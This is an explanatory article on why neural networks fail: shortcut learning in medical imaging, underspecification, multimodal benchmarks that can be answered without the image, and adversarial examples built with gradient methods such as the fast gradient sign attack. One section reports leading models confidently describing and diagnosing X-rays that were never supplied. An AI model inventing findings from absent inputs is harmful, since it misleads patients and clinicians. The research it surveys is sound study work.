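# Why neural networks misread data and give strange answers, and what testing could justify trusting them

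## What does a neural network do with data, and what counts as a mistake?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input numbers may represent a photograph, a heart trace or a sentence, and the output numbers represent an answer, such as the name of the object in the photograph. Programmers write the code for the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets most of the constants in it, often millions or billions of them, by adjusting them until the answers fit a large set of examples. Deep networks, which do their arithmetic in many successive stages, became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012, when a network called AlexNet was far better than earlier methods at naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Deep networks now read medical scans, help to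 steer cars and, as language models, write text.

Neural networks also fail in ways that ordinary software does not. A network that labels 97 of 100 photographs correctly may mislabel one of the other three with near-total confidence, though no person would misread the picture, and its builders may be unable to say why. People disagree about what evidence would justify relying on such a program where one failure can kill, and much of the disagreement stems from how the network's arithmetic works.

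### From pixels to probabilities

Handwritten digits are the usual teaching example. TU Delft's *Neural Networks* uses the MNIST collection, in which each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. A simple network receives each image as a list of 784 brightness values, with nothing to mark which of them belong to a stroke, a loop or the background.

Suppose a network must decide whether a four-pixel image shows a 1, a 4 or a 7. The top row has brightnesses 0.9 and 0.3, and the bottom row has 0.7 and 0.3. The network's first layer has two units, each with a number called a weight for every pixel. Each unit multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight for that pixel, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. Unit A has weights of +1 for the two left pixels and −1 for the two right ones, with a bias of zero, so its sum is 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.0. Unit B has the opposite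 weights and the same bias, so its sum is −1.0.

Each unit then applies a fixed rule to its sum. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and changes negative values to zero. Unit A therefore outputs 1.0 and unit B outputs 0. These outputs are the units' activations. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* uses "neuron" to mean just a weighted sum followed by such a rule. Unit A, in effect, detects images that are brighter on the left. Researchers call a pattern that a network detects and uses this way a feature.

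The last layer computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and adds a bias. Unit B's activation is zero, so it contributes nothing. If unit A's weights towards the three answers are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.4, and the biases are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, the sums are 2.0 for "1", 1.0 for "4" and 0.1 for "7". These sums are called logits. The program turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total.

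| Answer | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |
| Total | | 11.21 | 100% |

The network's answer is "1", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to that answer, is 66%. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* shows that the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. The probabilities must also sum to 100% over the listed answers, so the network would divide the full 100% among 1, 4 and 7 even if its input were a photograph of a cat shrunk to four pixels.

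Without the ReLU step, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A network with a single layer can separate its answers only along flat boundaries. Even so, a one-layer network with 7,840 weights in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* sorts small photographs of clothes into ten categories with about 83% accuracy. Curved boundaries need more layers between input and output, and practical networks have anywhere from a few layers to hundreds.

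### Training and the held-out test

In a real network, the weights start out random, and training improves them using images that people have labelled with the right answer. Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, called the loss. The standard choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer. If the four-pixel image in the example really is a 1, the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If it is a 7, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

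For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The gradient for each logit is the probability of that answer, minus 1 if the answer is right. With the label "7", the gradient is 0.66 for "1", 0.24 for "4" and −0.90 for "7". A small step against the gradient lowers the logits for "1" and "4" and raises the logit for "7". The same calculation, carried backwards layer by layer, gives the adjustment for every weight in the network. Calvin University's *Neural Models* lists five steps: take some data, compute the network's predictions, compute the loss, compute the gradient, adjust the weights. A computer repeats these steps many thousands of times. No one specifies which patterns matter, so if a smudge on the scanner glass happens to appear with the sevens, weights that respond to the smudge lower the loss just as well as weights that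 respond to the shape.

A low loss on the training images does not show that a network will classify new ones correctly, since a large network can simply memorise its training images. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples back for testing. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and a network that classifies 9,800 of the test images correctly has an accuracy of 98%. This is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new images from the same source, with the same sort of writers, the same scanners and the same mix of digits, but it may not hold for images from elsewhere. Theorists have proved limits on how far the error on new data can exceed the error in training, but *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025), a US expert committee's report, notes that these guarantees rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

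### Language models

A language model works the same way but has a longer list of possible answers. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 classifications in a row. The program usually picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

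The first phase of training needs no human labels, because the right answer is whatever token came next in a real text. The loss is lower when the model's prediction matches what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. In a second phase, post-training, developers use further examples and rewards to shape how the model responds, for instance so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. The arithmetic stays the same, but mistakes are harder to define. A digit has one correct label, while a question may have many acceptable replies, and a false statement can consist entirely of tokens that were each quite likely.

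### Ordinary errors, confident errors and unexplained outputs

For a classifier, a mistake is an answer that differs from the label. Labels can be unreliable, though, because the people who label images sometimes name the wrong object or miss one altogether, and some images have no clear answer. *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a blurry photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The best possible output is 60% and 40%, and a network that produces it will still be wrong on four such photographs in ten. These are ordinary errors, because the input was hard and the probabilities reflected that.

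In a confident error, the network puts, say, 99% on a wrong answer. A doctor or a braking controller can treat 60% as a reason for caution, but 99% gives no warning. One such error does not show that the confidence was too high, because one in a hundred answers given at 99% should be wrong. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, and it can be accurate without being well calibrated. Some confident answers are indefensible, though. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes a 2014 finding by the computer scientist Jeff Clune and his team that networks would classify wiggly lines as a starfish and black-and-yellow stripes as a school bus. A network with no option for "none of these" must pick one of its listed answers, but it doesn't have to give that answer a high probability.

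Some outputs are ones that nobody can explain, which depends on people's understanding as well as on the output. The same article describes how Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network in 1991 to steer a Humvee from a camera image. It drove well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. After long testing with different images, he found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. Unexplained outputs are not always wrong. The Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled everyone watching during the 2016 match in which it beat the champion Lee Sedol. "We still can't explain it," the robot ethicist Alan Winfield said a year later in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*. That hardly matters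 in Go, because the final position settles whether the move was good, but there is no such quick check for a tumour classifier.

### Why nobody can fix a network like a program

An engineer can usually trace a fault in a conventional program to particular lines, compare them with what the program was meant to do and correct them. A neural network runs the same few lines of code whether its answer is right or wrong. The difference lies in the weights, which anyone with access can print out, but no single weight corresponds to a rule. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, call the learned component "an unknown complex phenomenon".

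The obvious repair is to add the failed case to the training set and train again. This may well fix that case, but it also changes the network's answers on other inputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured such changes by comparing two networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the test images and correct errors on another 5%, leaving accuracy unchanged.

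In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they extended an ImageNet classifier to new categories: 9.2% of the images in the old categories changed from correctly to incorrectly classified. In a second comparison, the new network had a lower error rate on the old categories than the old network (22.3% against 25.6%), but 6.1% of the images still went from right to wrong. Special training methods reduce this share, and Yan and colleagues cut it from 6.4% to 2.4% in one experiment. None of the methods in either paper brought it to zero, so a network that has passed a test needs the whole test again after retraining.

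A deeper difficulty is that there is seldom a full specification to check the network against. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People recognise pedestrians without being able to write down necessary and sufficient conditions for being one, which is why engineers turned to learning from examples. Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training set is not a specification, because a specification covers inputs that nobody has tried, possibly infinitely many, while a training set lists particular cases and may not represent the rest. The National Academies committee accepts that data specify what a learned component should do, but adds that the specification will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the network giving sensible intermediate answers to inputs that fall between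 its training examples, and the arithmetic above does not guarantee that it will.

Salay and Czarnecki also assessed how many of the software-checking methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, still apply when a component lacks a specification or people can't understand how it works. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply, even if people can understand the component. With a specification but a component nobody can understand, testing is barely affected, but three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply. A deep network for spotting pedestrians has both problems. Engineers can still write partial specifications, for example that a slightly darker picture of the same street must give the same answer, and *Taxonomy of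 Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes the common practice of placing requirements on the training data and its coverage instead. Both approaches are useful, but they still don't define what a pedestrian is.

### Where an average is too little

A high-consequence application is one in which a single failure can kill people or cause irreversible loss. Engineers in such fields work to much stricter reliability targets than those in machine learning. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops systems for US national security, typically designs for 99.999% reliability, or "five nines". According to the National Academies report, a 5% error rate on ImageNet counts as excellent, while established methods for safety-critical software allow critical subsystems to fail only at rates below one in a billion.

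The comparison is rough, because an ImageNet score is measured per image and safety targets are usually set per hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of 5% would mean 5,400 misread pictures an hour. Most would do no harm, since the next picture or another sensor would correct them, and the committee concludes that designers must plan for perception that is often uncertain. But the rest of the system would then have to handle the network's errors, so 95% accuracy is still not enough by itself.

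Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 test images show a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. A network that misses all 20 loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and it might gain more than that by getting slightly better at telling vans from lorries. Training has the same bias because the loss is also an average, so a network can lower it by improving on common cases at the expense of rare ones. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says that machine learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy, and safety engineers about the worst case.

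In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies account, the car's perception system switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

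## Why do networks learn the wrong cue and still pass the test?

An average can hide rare failures, and it can also hide that a network gets the common cases right for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Pomerleau's steering network, which followed the grass verge instead of the road, is an early example of what researchers now call shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions of use. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a theoretical paper, compares such networks to Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums with its hoof. Hans was reacting to signals that its trainer gave unknowingly, and more sums from the same trainer would not have revealed this. A held-out test has the same weakness, because its examples contain the same cues as the training data.

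### How training settles on an easy cue

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect a lung disease from 1,000 X-rays, half of which show the disease. Staff mostly used a portable machine for the sick patients, and that machine leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. In 950 of the 1,000 images, the mark is present if the patient has the disease and absent if not. A network that responds only to the mark is therefore right 95% of the time in training, and about 95% of the time on held-out images from the same hospital. At a second hospital, staff use the portable machine for sick and healthy patients alike. The mark matches the diagnosis in only half of the images there, so the network's accuracy falls to 50%.

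The loss depends on the network's answers, not on whether it used the lungs or the mark. Training may not move the network from the mark to the lungs, even though the lungs would give the right answer in all 1,000 cases, because the gradient shrinks as the network grows confident. With two possible answers, each image pushes on the weights with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start that probability is 50%, so each image pushes with strength 0.5, and the total push towards a cue that fits every image is 500. The network learns the mark first because detecting it takes only a few weights, while recognising diseased lung takes many layers working together. Once the network relies on the mark with 95% confidence, the 950 images that fit the mark push with only 0.05 each, and the 50 exceptions push with 0.95 each, so each group contributes 47.5.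 The total push towards the lungs has fallen from 500 to 95, and half of it comes from 50 images that a large network can memorise. If the mark fitted all 1,000 images, confidence could rise towards 100% and the push would shrink towards zero.

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to settle on the simplest cue that is sufficient, and gradient starvation is the resulting loss of gradient for the other cues. *Gradient Starvation* demonstrates the effect with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different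 optimiser and several standard precautions against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

The paper also proves a version of this for two features of unequal strength that tend to occur together. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then dz₂/ds₁² < 0, so strengthening the stronger feature reduces what the network learns about the weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network that behaves almost linearly during training, which real networks do only roughly. Starvation can help if the strong cue remains reliable when the network is in use, because a network that ignores weak cues is less likely to fit noise.

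The cue a network learns first may not remain its main influence. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high ones, with red and green ink as a shortcut. The networks learned the colour almost at once, and the shape of the digit became the main influence only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the answer. Computing each adjustment to the network from a smaller batch of images weakened that reliance.

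The number of exceptions matters too, as the arithmetic above suggests. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, so that the digit usually indicated the category. They then tested the networks on photographs with random digits. ResNet-18, a common design, had an error rate of 4.3% after training without the shortcut. The rate rose to 11.5% when 15 in 16 training images carried the matching digit, and to 25.3% when 127 in 128 did. These networks still used the photographs to a large extent. In practice, a network usually uses a shortcut together with the intended cue, and its accuracy falls by less than in the hospital example.

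### Equal scores, different cues

In that example, a network that had learned to use the lungs would have scored better on the test. Often the two kinds of network score equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but work in different ways. Similarly, many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10, so checking the sum does not reveal which pair somebody chose.

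The group, most of whom worked at Google, tested for this by training the same network several times on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. The copies had near-equal held-out scores. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover, such as by comparing accuracy across groups of patients, adding noise to the images, or changing one detail that should not affect the answer. The copies performed differently on these tests in every application the group tried, including photographs, medical images, language and health records.

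Variation between copies distinguishes underspecification from an older explanation, in which the training data reward the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, so a network must use the ink to get the best possible test score. Every well-trained copy should then have the same defect, and fixing it will lower test accuracy. When copies differ, at least one may already use better cues without losing accuracy, but the ordinary test cannot identify it. The product's behaviour in use then depends on something as arbitrary as a random seed. Stress tests can find the better copy, but only for behaviours that somebody thought to test.

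### The hospital as a cue

The best-known cases come from medical imaging. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained networks on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, then tested them on new patients. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

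| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a test set that pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai images, the network trained on both scored 0.931, far above its result at either hospital alone. This is because Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the two collections, so a network can greatly raise its score by ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH ones. A rule that ranked images by hospital and ignored their content scored 0.861. Another network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. In some images, heatmaps of the regions that most affected the answer highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body.

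To check whether prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on its own test set but no better in Indiana.

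The network trained on both collections also had the highest score in Indiana, so the shortcut inflated its test result more than it damaged its ability to detect pneumonia. Some accounts of the study say the networks detected hospitals instead of disease, which is too strong. However, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the uncertainty around the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

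DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that reportedly detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of illness and failed at new hospitals. They wrote that the way researchers had assembled the training images was nearly ideal for producing shortcuts. They also warned that passing a test at another hospital doesn't prove that a network is sound. A shortcut may work there too, for instance if that hospital also uses portable machines for its sickest patients.

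A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examined the data instead of the finished classifiers. It used networks each designed to detect one kind of shortcut, and checked whether they could tell the COVID-19 images from the others. In COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, they could do so from differences in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut.

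### Confident answers from a few pixels

Networks can also rely on cues that, unlike a hospital marker, mean nothing to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that hides an image's pixels one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. The researchers used it to blank all but 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph, leaving about 50 dots. A ResNet-18 network that classified 95.2% of the whole photographs correctly still classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, with slightly higher confidence on average. Four people who looked at 100 such remnants got 19.2% right, against about 94% for people who see whole photographs. Carter and colleagues call this fault overinterpretation, meaning strong confidence based on parts of an image that contain nothing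 meaningful.

The team then trained new networks only on the remnants, and these scored 95.0% on the remnants of test images. The researchers conclude that the dots are real statistical patterns in the benchmark. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the first network helped choose the dots while the whole photograph was available, and the choice may carry that network's answer. Another result is harder to explain away. When shown one ResNet-18's remnants, a second ResNet-18, identical except for its random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. The two networks had nearly the same test score but were using different parts of the same pictures, as underspecification would predict.

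On ImageNet's larger photographs, a network needed on average 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels it needed were often near the border. Some cues made more sense, such as bamboo for a giant panda, the plate and table for a pizza, and the sky for a traffic light. Bamboo is a good clue to a panda in a photograph collection, but a network that relies on it could mislabel bamboo in a garden centre as a panda.

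### Right answers without the picture

The same fault has turned up in far larger systems. Multimodal models take pictures as well as text, and developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well they understand pictures. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on six of these benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was near the top of that range on the medical ones.

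These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because guessing also earns marks. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its score. The questions have up to five options, and random guessing would score about 20%. Without the pictures, the model kept 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a vision test.

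Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model had 3 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in the leading models. On held-out questions it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described features of X-rays it had never received, and these were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The wording of the questions and the pattern of the options were evidently enough to predict most of the answers.

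Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft had found something similar a year earlier. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), they removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Many of these questions describe the patient, and a good doctor could answer some from the description alone. The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing.

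When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the picture dropped to 20%. Irrelevant options should make a question easier, and with the picture they did, raising the score to 90.9%. So the model's success without the picture had depended on the original options. It may have memorised some of the questions, which are available online, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together as options.

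*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reported that text-only models were about as accurate as multimodal ones on chest X-rays, but that only models that actually used the image performed as well as radiologists. This conflicts with the ReXVQA result, most likely because some question sets are easier to answer without the image than others.

### Is the benchmark or the model at fault?

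When a model that cannot take images beats radiologists on an X-ray benchmark, the benchmark is clearly at fault. Carter took a similar view of overinterpretation, calling it "a dataset problem" in MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*. But a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. Finding out requires changing the image and seeing whether the answer changes.

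Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, swapping each picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original pictures and 51.7% after the swap. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers, but they acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read. The model must still have been using the pictures, since it could hardly have found the new answer half the time without them.

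Asadi and colleagues tried to repair the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This removed about three quarters of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks they cleaned. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning. That is below chance, probably because deleting the questions a model gets right from the text leaves a surplus of questions whose text points to a wrong answer. The team therefore recommends using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

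The models are also partly at fault. The team wrote another 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, such as a request to interpret a chest X-ray with no X-ray attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from absent scans, its answers were skewed towards disease and often included heart attacks and skin cancer. These errors can't be blamed on leaks in the benchmark, because the right response was to point out that the picture was missing. In a hospital, a model could give a patient a diagnosis based on a scan that failed to upload. GPT-4o, an older model, usually declined to answer the 175 NEJM questions when the picture was absent. Declining was the safest behaviour, but it earned GPT-4o a score of 3.4%, far lower than guessing would have.

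### Where shortcuts sit and what removes them

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested whether a shortcut sits in one part of a network, where engineers might be able to remove it. They divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and others on data without it. They used CIFAR-10 photographs with digits, pictures of birds whose background matched the species group, and portraits in which hair colour correlated with gender. No single block accounted for the whole effect. Earlier blocks mostly picked up the shortcut, while later ones mostly lost the intended feature. The location also varied with the shortcut, as networks picked up the digit in earlier layers than the link between hair colour and gender.

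In one of their measurements, training only the final layer on data without the shortcut removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors, depending on the images and the network. The earlier layers must therefore still have detected much of what the task required, but the final layer had not used it. Training one layer takes little computation, but someone must notice the shortcut before they can provide data without it. Other adjustments to particular layers, such as freezing them or changing how fast they learn, worked only in some cases. Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that a general recipe of this kind exists.

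Some remedies do not require knowing what the shortcut is. *Gradient Starvation* proposes penalizing large logits instead of large weights, as is usual. The network then cannot become extremely confident from one cue, so the training images keep supplying gradient for others. In the crescent experiment, this restored the curved boundary. The penalty spreads learning over more cues, but it does not separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Carter and colleagues blanked a random fifth of the pixels in every image, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise degraded photographs from 75.1% to 80.4% and lowered it on clean ones by one percentage point. Averaging the outputs of several networks also made the answers depend on more of the image. Carter and colleagues recommend both methods for high-stakes uses, but not as a substitute for better data.

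A thousand more X-rays from the hospital with the portable machine would contain the same mark, so more data is not necessarily better data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes this point about medical images in general, and recommends more accurate labels and checks for bias before training starts. Balancing the sources, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates, removes a cue that somebody has already identified. For object recognition, MIT EECS suggests photographing things against plain backgrounds, which would remove many cues at once but make the pictures less like the scenes in which people use the network.

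A supervising program can also check for shortcuts while a system is in use. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of models that interpret heart images, in which such a program compared each answer with the answer the model gave without the image. If the two matched, the image had probably played no part. The check eliminated descriptions of missing images without reducing diagnostic accuracy. It cannot catch a shortcut inside the image, such as a surgeon's ink, because removing the image also removes the ink.

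## Why can a change too small to see alter the answer?

Image classifiers can fail when nothing in the picture has visibly changed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that networks classified correctly and altered the pixels by amounts too small to notice, which made the networks give wrong answers that the researchers had chosen. They called these pictures adversarial examples. Such pictures almost never arise by chance, because the alteration has to fit the network. They matter even when nobody is trying to fool the network, because they show that its answers depend partly on something other than what people see in the picture.

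### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

The backward calculation used to adjust a network's weights in training also gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. A search for an adversarial example uses these rates to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer to the image x + r. An exact solution is usually too hard to find, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r), where the loss treats the wrong answer as the label. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network towards the wrong answer, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

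The search succeeded on every image tested, with several networks that classify digits or photographs. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich", although their subjects were unrelated. The average alteration over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes too small to see rarely alter the answer. Changes chosen to cause errors, averaging 0.058 per pixel, reduced a small digit-recognition network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while random noise five times as large made it misread only 5% of them. The researchers describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, which is why random tests usually miss them.

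The alterations also fooled networks other than the one they were designed for. The same small network misread 20% of the images that the team had altered to fool a larger one, but none of the images with somewhat larger random noise. Some alterations even fooled networks trained on entirely different images. An explanation therefore has to account for why a tiny, deliberately chosen change has such a large effect and why separately trained networks share weaknesses.

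### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that tiny changes can alter a network's answer because the network is too close to linear, and that even a weighted sum of many inputs is enough to cause the problem. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the nonlinearity of deep networks.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers by computing a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ from n pixels. The score is the logit of the wrong answer minus the logit of the right one, so the classifier is correct while the score is negative. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every pixel with a positive weight is brightened by ε and every pixel with a negative weight is darkened by ε. This change, written ε·sign(w), adds ε|wᵢ| to the score for each pixel i. The total increase is εmn, where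 m is the mean absolute weight.

With 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. A classifier that is 99.9% confident in the right answer has a score of about −6.9. The shift raises this to 3.1, which makes the classifier 96% confident in the wrong answer, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

If the signs are random instead, most of the pushes cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n, so it is about 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1 when the weights are all of similar size. A change of that size moves the score from −6.9 to −6.8 at worst, and the confidence stays at 99.9%. The aimed change moves the score 100 times as far as a typical random one, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

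To attack a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel in place of the weights. Units such as the ReLU are designed to behave almost linearly because that makes training easier, so the researchers expected the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with a mean confidence of 97.6%. That change is a quarter of the brightness range and easy to see, though people can still read the digits. On an ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, changed the answer of a much larger network.

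The method also worked on a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The classifier told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error before the change and 99% error after it, so the effect does not require depth. A later, stronger attack called projected gradient descent repeats the gradient step many times in small moves, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

### Evidence against the linear account

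A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as none of its units switches between zero and a positive value. Its possible inputs therefore fall into a huge number of regions, each with its own linear formula. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, wrote a program that finds every region boundary on a straight line between two images. They found many boundaries between an image and its altered version, typically more than on a line of the same length in a random direction. If the linear account were literally true, both images would lie in the same region.

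The "too linear" account could survive this if neighbouring regions had nearly the same formula. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the altered one. They differed by more than 250% on average, so the first gradient is a poor guide to the rest of the path. They also found that in networks trained against adversarial examples, the same change in the input crossed as few as a fifth as many boundaries. The more resistant networks were therefore more linear, the opposite of what the account would suggest.

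Many small pushes can still add up to a large change in the network's output. The one-step attack can work even if the gradient changes, as long as enough of the pushes keep pointing in a harmful direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, still presents this calculation as the cleanest explanation. The calculation doesn't explain why training gives a network so many weights, or gradients, that an attacker can line up, or why different networks end up with similar ones.

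### Useful patterns that people cannot see

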